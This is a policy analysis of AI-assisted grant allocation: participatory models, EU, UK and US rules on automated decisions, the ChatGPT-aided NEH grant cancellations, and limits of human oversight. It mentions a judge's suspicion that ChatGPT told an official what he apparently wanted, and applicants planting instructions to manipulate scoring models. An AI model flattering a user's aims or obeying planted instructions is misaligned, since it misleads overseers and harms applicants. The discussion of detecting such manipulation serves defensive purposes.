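Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance from the donor, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A program used these choices to model how that person weighed the factors. Participants could check and correct their own models. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda count. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place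 none, as in this invented example.

| Recipient | Volunteer's model | Recipient's model | Staff member's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| School | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Distant shelter | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each recipient comes first in one ranking, so counting only first places would give a tie. The school wins under the Borda count because nobody ranks it last.

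WeBuildAI meets much of the demand for self-government, because the people affected decided how to weigh distance against need. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had made decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that people are more inclined to trust an AI tool when they understand how and why it uses certain data. The paper also warns that repeated consultation without visible results can tire people out.

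The design would be hard to copy for grants. The algorithm uses facts that a recipient can't easily fake, such as its distance from a bakery or the poverty rate of its district, whereas most grant applications are persuasive prose. A small group of participants also represented everyone else, and their models reflected their priorities at the time. A community that used such a rule for years would need to rebuild it as its members and their views changed.

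### European law: a right not to be judged by machine alone

The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, comes close to putting the moral argument into law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A grant fund could ask applicants for consent, but those who would lose their chance of a grant by refusing may not be consenting freely.

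In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores artists for a foundation. If the foundation nearly always follows the scores, having a staff member sign off may not exempt the process from Article 22 of the GDPR.

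The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The group reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that national governments dropped this change from their first compromise draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, so the original Article 22 remains the law for now.

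The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must have it overseen by people with the necessary training and authority. It must also inform the people affected, a duty listed in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions.

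The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city could therefore use an AI for several years to decide on housing aid before these duties apply.

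### British law: a right to challenge the machine

Britain inherited Article 22 but has replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now generally let a machine make significant decisions about people, as long as it informs them about each decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the data protection regulator's description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

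Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. If a fund for disabled artists used such data, it would usually need the applicants' explicit consent, or a specific legal basis, before letting an AI decide alone.

Under the Act, a system decides alone if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

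When a person spot-checks only a sample of the decisions, the rest are still fully automated. If the fund with fifty applications checks five of them, that leaves 45. The fund may still work this way, but it must provide the four safeguards to any applicant whom a fully automated decision significantly affects.

Adding a person can therefore reduce an applicant's rights. An applicant rejected by an AI alone can demand a human review. If a person was meaningfully involved in the rejection, these particular safeguards don't apply, even if that person made a poor decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens during the decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards on request. Organisations have an incentive to claim human involvement to avoid having to provide human intervention. An impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence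 that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that redefine meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the ICO, plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### American rules for federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo by White House budget director Russell Vought that replaced one from the Biden administration. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics, which may help explain why the approach survived a change of president.

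The memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as access to government programmes. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and they must stop using systems that don't comply.

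The memo suits grants better than the European rules do in two respects. It covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, and a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency can't escape the duties by having a person sign off. Vought also recognises both cases for human oversight, listing among the risks people manipulating an AI into error and the use of AI where those affected reasonably expect a human to be responsible.

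However, the protection has large gaps. Loans and public housing are on the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but grants aren't, so an agency has to judge whether its grant programme meets the general definition of high-impact. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons. The memo gives the public no rights, so a rejected applicant can't use it to demand a review in court.

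### Private funds and DAOs

The table shows how these rules would probably apply if an AI had the last word.

| Allocator and applicants | Rules that would probably apply |
|---|---|
| EU city deciding on residents' emergency housing aid | Article 22 now, and the AI Act's oversight duties later |
| EU foundation paying artists a living allowance | Article 22 |
| UK foundation paying artists a living allowance | The four British safeguards |
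| EU or UK foundation funding clubs and charities | Usually none of the rules on automated decisions |
| US federal agency funding research institutes | Vought's memo, if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision |
| US private foundation | None of the rules described here |
| DAO paying anonymous wallets | Possibly Article 22 or the British safeguards, but hard to enforce |

European data protection law protects individuals, so it doesn't protect clubs and charities. A choir's application may include its director's name and career, but the decision is about the choir. It is less clear whether the law protects the developer of a one-person software project, who may lose a year's income if the grant is refused. The AI Act's oversight duties don't cover a choir's grant either, because it isn't essential public assistance.

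A private fund in the EU still has a few duties under the AI Act. Since the 2026 amendments, it must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the original one. The EU also now lets organisations process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to look for bias in AI systems that aren't high-risk. A foundation could use this to check whether its model marks down applicants from a particular ethnic group.

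With DAOs, the more basic problem is that it may be unclear who has to comply. Both the GDPR and the British rules put their duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. In a DAO, this might be the developers, the delegates or the thousands of members who voted for the AI. An applicant in Lisbon may have a right to human intervention and still not know whom to ask. Even when someone replies, the right has little value if a smart contract has already paid the winners and nobody can reverse the payment. A DAO could name a group to answer applicants and hold payments until that group has dealt with any challenges. It would have to write this into its own rules, because no regulator is likely to do it first.

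## Do human overseers catch bad allocations?

The legal duties of oversight in Europe, Britain and the United States rest on the assumption that a person who reviews an AI's output will notice when it is wrong. That assumption was tested in April 2025, when the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature. ChatGPT had helped choose many of the grants to cut, and several people had the chance to see that its reasons made little sense.

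The failure came from the question the government asked and from what people did with the answers. Nobody had manipulated the model. The grantees had written about their projects for human reviewers, in some cases years earlier, and had no reason to expect an AI to read what they wrote.

### One question for more than a thousand grants

The fullest account is McMahon (2026), *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a federal judge's ruling of 7 May 2026 on the grantees' lawsuits. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff did the first review, rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to DEI and related subjects. They passed the list to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE),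 a White House cost-cutting body. Neither had ever worked in grant administration or reviewed humanities research.

Fox took the grants that staff had marked as not applicable and put the short description of each into ChatGPT. Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the model to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters, about twenty words. Fox didn't define DEI and later admitted to being unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The spreadsheet of answers had about 1,160 rows.

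The words "at all" make the standard very easy to meet. Nearly every project in the humanities relates to a people, a culture or a history, so a cooperative reader can usually find a connection.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Digitising radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced city officials to favour plastics |
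| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | The work celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Discussions about Chinese American war veterans | They recognise the veterans' contributions |

ChatGPT answered no for a similar programme in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would discuss books about war. The two projects were not identical, but McMahon concluded that the veterans' ethnicity explained the different answers.

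McMahon also suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but many of the answers have a simpler explanation. A concert archive does relate loosely to inclusion, so "yes" is a defensible answer to the question Fox wrote. The serious mistake was treating that "yes" as grounds to cancel the grant.

Some grantees may have lost funding because of wording that had helped them under earlier criteria. A whaling museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT cited this as a link to DEI. The law governing the NEH requires it to pay particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented, so applicants had good reason to use such words.

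### The people who could have stopped it

Fox and Cavanaugh looked at the short descriptions, the size of each grant and how much of it was unspent. They didn't open the applications or the projects' websites. McMahon found no evidence that either of them checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with the model. Fox pasted the reasons word for word into the lists of grants to cancel.

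This is weak evidence of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, although it looks like it. Fox still defended ChatGPT's answers when lawyers questioned him under oath. He testified that a cancelled grant for a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was rightly labelled DEI because it focused on Jewish cultures and women's voices. Before first meeting the NEH's leaders, he had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay" and sorted grants under headings that included "Craziest Grants". Someone who wants to cancel a grant is not deferring to a machine when it gives him a reason to do so. ChatGPT supplied a separate written reason for each grant, which made a mass cancellation look like a long series of individual decisions.

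Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, came closer to the kind of overseer the law calls for. Nobody told him that the reasons came from ChatGPT, but he still wrote to Fox on 1 April that a project should keep its money wherever the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component. In the same email, he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his proposal, and DOGE staff typed his signature on the termination letters and sent them out. They had listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

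NEH staff had also done part of an overseer's job by judging that these grants had nothing to do with DEI and marking them as not applicable. Fox used the AI to overturn those judgements, the reverse of normal oversight, in which people review the AI's decisions.

DOGE's hurry made careful review less likely. Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. In the three weeks between the first meeting and the main batch of terminations, two people working full time could have spent ten minutes on each of the 1,477 grants.

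It is unclear how many grants ended because of ChatGPT. McMahon counts 1,057 that ended because of a supposed link to DEI, and the final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings by NEH staff. Other grants ended only because the previous administration had awarded them. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, therefore overstates ChatGPT's role in writing that DOGE adopted its outputs wholesale as the basis for terminating all of the more than 1,400 grants.

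### Blaming the software

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon compared the government to a lawyer who files invented citations and blames the AI that wrote them. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own".

McMahon held that the government had violated the right to free speech by punishing viewpoints, and the right to equal protection by sorting grants according to characteristics such as race, religion and sex. McMahon also held that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. These findings did not depend on the use of AI, and all three could have stood if Fox had written every reason by hand. ChatGPT made the case easier to prove because its answers included the forbidden criterion in writing hundreds of times. Ascher notes that courts very rarely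 see such direct evidence of discrimination.

McMahon ordered the government to undo the terminations. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reported at the end of June that the NEH had begun to restore the grants. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which lists the case as ongoing.

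### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The NEH case involved unusually determined officials, but Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that good intentions are enough for effective oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that oversight be "meaningful". In Green's view, all of them rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, an ability that research has mostly failed to find.

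A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest policy to get around, because an organisation can add a person who signs whatever the machine produces. Policies that give people discretion only help if those people know when to use it. The policies on meaningful oversight don't define it, but they generally call for reviewers who can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that the ability to overrule the algorithm is already common and doesn't improve results, and that the other two abilities either don't help or are very hard to achieve.

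Green also objects that promising oversight can do harm even when the reviewers do their best. The promise reassures the public about a tool that might otherwise look too unreliable to use, and it shifts the blame for errors from the leaders who chose the tool to the people who operate it, such as a volunteer who has to approve 500 scores in an afternoon.

At the NEH, the blame shifted differently. McDonald's name and email address were on the letters, although McDonald had tried to save some of the grants, and the government later blamed ChatGPT. The effect was similar, because grantees could not see the people who had made the decisions.

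Green would have the main check happen before anyone uses the tool. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned form of human review works. It would publish both, and could use the tool only after public review and approval. If officials trust a tool so little that they expect to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

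A publication rule would have forced DOGE to disclose its one-line question, and some of the scholars whose grants were at stake would surely have pointed out what was wrong with it. But such a rule works only if the organisation follows its own procedures. DOGE ignored a law that already specified who could decide on the NEH's grants, and it might have ignored a publication rule too.

A small fund may also find Green's standard too strict. If its alternative is a tired committee whose choices depend heavily on who reads each application, an imperfect model with imperfect review could be an improvement. The fund would need to compare the two in a trial, because adding a reviewer does not guarantee that a model is safe.

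### Too much trust and misplaced doubt

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a reviewer misses a copied application that the AI didn't flag. They may also follow the machine against the evidence, as when a reviewer rejects an application that the AI marked as having no budget, even though the budget is on page four. Green cites research showing that experts are susceptible too, and that the bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. This casts doubt on one of the several safeguards Ascher recommends, which is to train officials about the known weaknesses of language models.

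Green gives the example of London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. If one match in five was correct, for example, the officers would judge three in five to be correct.

People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. US judges who receive computer-generated risk scores often ignore recommendations to release defendants before trial. Studies that Green cites found that this raised detention rates, and that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A grant reviewer who can overrule an AI could likewise use that power mainly to approve applicants it rejected who seem familiar, adding favouritism to the AI's errors.

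Even so, Green accepts that advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate. The findings are compatible. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 60 out of 100 decisions right, the AI alone gets 80, and the reviewer with the AI's advice gets 72. The advice has made the reviewer more accurate, but the result is still worse than using the AI alone. A study that compares the reviewer's results only with and without advice will report a success, so a fund should ask how the AI would have done by itself.

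The popular remedy of giving people explanations didn't help them make better use of an algorithm's predictions in the experiments that Green cites. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in one this happened even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

The NEH case suggests an exception. Some of ChatGPT's reasons were so poor that they helped McDonald to object. It had justified cancelling a project to digitise antique flap books by saying that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When a lawyer later showed McDonald this reason, he said that it mischaracterised the grant. A bad reason can help somebody who knows the subject and is willing to doubt to recognise a bad decision, but Fox read the same kind of reasons and found them convincing. This advantage may also shrink as models improve, since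 models that write better can make a wrong decision sound sensible.

An AI can influence reviewers even when they don't follow its recommendation. When judges, law students and members of the public saw a risk score in simulated court cases, they gave more weight to the risk of reoffending and less to other considerations. If a fund's AI writes summaries that focus on each team's track record, reviewers may start to favour experienced teams without noticing. Checking the summaries for errors wouldn't reveal this, because every statement in them could be true.

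Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, which a judge can't look up. Even so, Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. People should be better at catching factual errors in an AI's reading of a grant application than Green's evidence implies, because a reviewer can open the application and see whether it contains a budget. But a reviewer deciding whether a project deserves a 6 or an 8 has nothing to look up and is in much the same position as the judge.

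### What a reviewer needs

The NEH case most clearly supports the condition that reviewers have authority to overrule the AI. McDonald saw that some of the reasons were inadequate and said so before the letters went out, but changed nothing. The American judges had full authority and often used it badly, so authority is necessary but not enough. A reviewer also has to know that an AI was involved. McDonald testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end, and might have objected to the whole list if anyone had mentioned that AI was used.

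Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the AI. Fox and Cavanaugh had the same few lines of text that they gave ChatGPT, so even a sincere attempt to check its answers would have missed anything those lines left out. A reviewer who reads the full application or calls the applicant can find errors that don't show in the AI's input. This reasoning is sound but unproven, because one badly run process can't show what would have happened with better information. Green also warns that people tend to rely on the machine even when they have all the relevant information.

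Ascher takes the requirement further and argues that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review the results. That rule is workable for an AI that extracts facts from applications, but it would prohibit most uses of an AI that scores merit, because nobody can look up the correct score. A fund could partly satisfy the rule by having the AI cite the passage that supports each claim, so that a reviewer can at least check the facts the score depends on.

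Reviewers need enough time to read an application and check its claims. In two minutes, a reviewer can notice a missing budget but can't test a claim about how many people use a piece of software. More time helps reviewers who want to find errors, but the NEH case shows that it isn't always enough. Fox had many months to reconsider before testifying and still agreed with ChatGPT.

Reviewers, like the jurors in deep funding, can also write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. The NEH staff did something like this by accident. Because they had rated the grants before anyone consulted ChatGPT, a court could later see which projects the AI had moved from "not applicable" to "yes". The ratings didn't protect the grants, since DOGE was free to ignore them. The argument that recording a judgement first improves decisions is stronger than the evidence for it. Reviewers also save no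 time by using an AI if they have to judge each application independently first.

Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. People struggle to estimate how accurate an algorithm is, according to the studies Green cites. They can hardly improve without learning which of their corrections were right, and grant reviewers seldom learn this.

Some regulators use how often reviewers disagree with the AI as a proxy for whether they catch its mistakes. Green notes guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. But frequent agreement can also reflect good work earlier in the process. NEH chairs normally accepted more than 90% of their expert council's recommendations because they trusted the peer review behind them. The disagreement rate also doesn't measure whether reviewers overrule the AI's mistakes or its correct decisions. If the AI gets 50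 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who overrules those 50 has the same disagreement rate as one who overrules 50 correct decisions.

| Reviewer | Decisions overruled | Errors fixed | Good decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Overrules at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |

A fund can tell these reviewers apart by planting errors. It takes applications on which several careful readers agree, attaches a wrong score and a plausible reason to each, and mixes them in with the real ones. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the fund can estimate that the reviewer catches about 40% of such errors, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. The fund can then show the reviewer the 12 they missed. The planted errors must not affect real awards, and the test covers only the kinds of error the fund thought to plant. It would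 still give the fund the evidence that Green says policymakers rarely ask for.

### Appeals that repeat the mistake

Applicants may notice errors that reviewers miss, and the right to ask for a human review afterwards depends on their doing so. Green objects that this right puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it.

The NEH's grantees had little evidence at first. The termination letter that McMahon reproduces gave general reasons, such as a change in the agency's priorities, and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The government initially gave the court 27 documents, which contained nothing about AI. Records showing the use of ChatGPT emerged only after the court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. The grantees won 13 months after losing their money, with the help of national associations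 that could pay for a long lawsuit. An applicant who loses a $10,000 community grant is unlikely to go to court.

Delay can cause harm that a later court victory may not repair. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant to write a book and says that the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to do it. The government ended the grant four weeks before it was due to start. In July 2025 the court put the cancellations on hold, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the court did not order the NEH to pay.

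The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far greater damage, even though parents had a right to appeal. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It made many of them repay their entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small paperwork mistakes. From 2013, an algorithm helped select which claims officials examined, and it treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Until 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so judges generally applied the same rule to parents who appealed. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

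The algorithm affected who came under suspicion, but the repayment rule ruined families, and the people hearing the appeals applied the same rule. An appeal at the NEH could have failed in the same way. A conscientious reviewer asked again whether a Boston Pops archive relates "at all" to DEI might have given the same answer as ChatGPT. To save the grant, the reviewer would have needed the authority to reject that question.

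## Which decisions should go to people, and how should they get there?

CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network supported by UKRI, used AI to reject half of the proposals in a funding call before anyone had read them. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that academics were dismayed. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that within ten days CRANE had promised to redo the whole review, which means doing the reading that the AI was supposed to save.

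A fund that uses AI because its members lack time can't send every decision to a person, so it has to use its limited reviewer hours where they are most likely to change a bad result. The calculations below use the fund with fifty applications and ten grants of $10,000, and assume that one reviewer needs twenty minutes to read an application.

### Large sums, disagreement and doubt

The simplest rule is to have a person review every award above a certain size. Suppose a DAO makes five grants of $50,000 and 45 grants of $2,000. Reviewing only the five large grants covers 74% of the money. UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would verify higher-risk awards in person, for instance by interview. Applicants can stay under a threshold by asking for slightly less or by splitting a project in two, so a fund should add up everything that a group and its partners request in a year. The rule doesn't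 help the fund with fifty applications, because all its grants are the same size.

Another option is to run several models and send the cases on which they disagree to a person. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three language models the same search results and asked them 1,189 yes-or-no questions about events that had already been settled. The last column below is calculated from Kota's accuracy figures.

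| Models' answers | Questions | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| All agree, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

A person who checked 100 of the split questions would find about 42 errors, compared with 17 in 100 questions picked at random. But the split questions contain only 44% of all errors. To find 94%, people would have to check every question outside the first row, which is more than half of all the questions.

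The models often made the same mistakes. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Letting the models debate didn't help, because they changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones. Kota's questions also weren't written to fool a model. Models all tend to favor polished prose, so disagreement between them is better for finding honest confusion than for finding cheats.

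The fund can also use a model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right to decide which cases go to people. Computer scientists call the general problem learning to defer, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes as the study of systems that either decide a case or delegate it to a human expert. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) notes that a language model's estimates are informative but imperfectly calibrated. For example, a model that reports 90% confidence might be right only 75% of the time.

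The most doubtful decision may not be the one most worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which answers people should check, one by the risk of error and the other by how much a review would achieve. The second left less risk after the review, given the study's assumptions about which errors people can act on. A fund can estimate the value of a review as

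value = p × h × L

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, h is the chance that a reviewer corrects it, and L is how much the mistake would harm the community. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Decision | p | h | L | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two similar projects for tenth place | 50% | 20% | $500 | $50 |
| Funding a top scorer that claims 5,000 users | 10% | 80% | $10,000 | $800 |

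The first decision is about as likely to be wrong as right, but a mistake would do little harm and a reviewer couldn't do much better. The second is probably right, but if it's wrong, a whole grant could be lost, and a few phone calls could prevent that.

All these methods have the same weakness. If people see only the cases that a model or a rule passes to them, the fund learns nothing about the other decisions.

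### Random checks and the price of cheating

Random spot-checks do reach those decisions, and applicants can't avoid them by changing what they write. Suppose two of the fifty applications are manipulated and a reviewer reads ten chosen at random. The first manipulated application stays out of the sample with a chance of 40 in 50, and the second then stays out with a chance of 39 in 49. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

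1 − (40 × 39) / (50 × 49) ≈ 36%

| Manipulated applications | Chance that ten random checks catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

The table's figures hold only if reviewers recognise every manipulation they see. If they recognise only half, the 36% falls to 19%. A clean sample also doesn't rule out manipulation in the remaining applications. Even if eleven of the fifty applications were manipulated, ten random checks would miss all eleven about 6% of the time.

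Spot-checks might still deter people, if the penalty is large enough. Let q be the chance of detection, P the penalty and G the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

q × P > (1 − q) × G

With a $10,000 grant and a 20% chance of detection, the right-hand side is $8,000, so the penalty must exceed $40,000 to deter an applicant whose project has no honest chance of a grant. An average applicant who cheats also gives up a one-in-five chance of winning the grant honestly, worth $2,000, so a penalty of $30,000 would be enough.

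Few community funds could collect either sum from a volunteer group, let alone an anonymous wallet. A ban from future rounds costs an average applicant about $2,000 a round, so it would have to last fifteen rounds to cost them $30,000.

The fund can make the same ten checks much more effective by using them on the ten winners. Cheats gain only if they win, so a reviewer will check every successful cheat, and q rises from 20% to the share of manipulations that reviewers recognise.

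| Share of manipulations that reviewers recognise | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $10,000 |
| 80% | More than $2,500 |
| 95% | More than $526 |

Checking the winners takes three hours and twenty minutes. Reviewers should recognise nearly every planted instruction if they read the text exactly as the model received it, but they will miss more of the invented achievements. When they disqualify a winner, they also need to check the applicant who moves up.

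### The forty rejections

Checking only the winners misses any honest applicant whom the model scored too low. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) suggests that there could be many. Yusuf had six openly available models score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The best model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. If the example fund's model agreed with reviewers that weakly, its ten winners would include about three of the reviewers' top ten, compared with two if the winners were picked at random.

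These models are small and far behind the best ones of late 2026. Individual reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more than with the model, with average correlations of 0.24 and 0.19. Members of the final panels agreed with each other much more than with the model, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.14. Yusuf concludes that such models might help identify the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer, but can't replace the panel.

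A fund can look for wrong rejections by reading a random sample of them and by letting applicants appeal. A random sample can reveal a mistake that affects many applicants, such as a model that marks down anyone who writes plainly. Appeals can reveal mistakes in single cases, because applicants know their own files. If a model overlooked the budget on page four, the applicant will notice at once and a reviewer can confirm it in a minute.

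Appeals should be free, and some European and British applicants already have a legal right to contest a fully automated decision. The fund can keep the work manageable by asking each applicant to name a specific error. Without that rule, all forty might appeal, which would take one reviewer more than thirteen hours. Experienced applicants are probably more willing to appeal than first-timers, so the fund still needs the random sample to find wrong rejections that nobody appeals.

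### When will a challenger risk a deposit?

Members may know things about a winner that a reviewer doesn't know and a model wasn't given, such as the fact that a winning choir disbanded last year. A fund can publish the winning applications and let anyone challenge them. To discourage baseless challenges, it can require a deposit that challengers get back, with a reward, only if their challenge succeeds.

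Let p be the challenger's estimate of the chance of winning, R the reward, D the deposit, and c the cost of gathering evidence. The challenge is worth making if the expected reward exceeds the expected loss:

p × R > (1 − p) × D + c

Solving for p gives

p > (D + c) / (R + D)

With a reward of $500 and $50 of effort, the deposit determines how confident a challenger has to be.

| Deposit | Confidence needed |
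|---|---|
| $50 | 18% |
| $200 | 36% |
| $1,000 | 70% |

A large deposit filters out weak challenges, along with sound ones from people who don't have $1,000 to spare. The fund can deter fewer sound challenges by letting the judges return the deposit when a losing challenge was reasonable.

The applicant in eleventh place has a much stronger incentive to challenge, because they receive $10,000 if any winner loses their place. With a $200 deposit, that applicant gains on average from any challenge with more than a 2.3% chance of success, and could challenge all ten winners. A fund can remove most of this incentive by filling a vacant place by lot from ten runners-up. Each runner-up then expects to gain only $1,000 from a vacancy, and needs a 15% chance of success to make a challenge worthwhile.

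### A $750 bond and a $7 million bet

UMA, a blockchain service, has run a system of deposits and challenges on a large scale. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and somebody has to declare who won. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, as *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) explains. The answer stands unless somebody disputes it during the challenge period, in which case holders of UMA's token vote. Kota reports that the challenge period lasts two hours to two days, that voting takes 48 to 96 hours, and that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals.

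At that rate, a grant fund would hear one dispute for every 67 awards. The other 66 could still include mistakes, since an award may go unchallenged only because nobody checked it.

The votes have gone badly in several large cases. In March 2025 traders had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market settled on "yes" although the two countries had announced no agreement, and that the bond for proposing an answer was $750. That is about 0.01% of the money at stake. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, attributes the result to a single actor with about 25% of UMA's voting power. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, five wallets control 45.6% of the votes. UMA also penalises voters on the losing side, so small holders have good reason to vote with the large ones.

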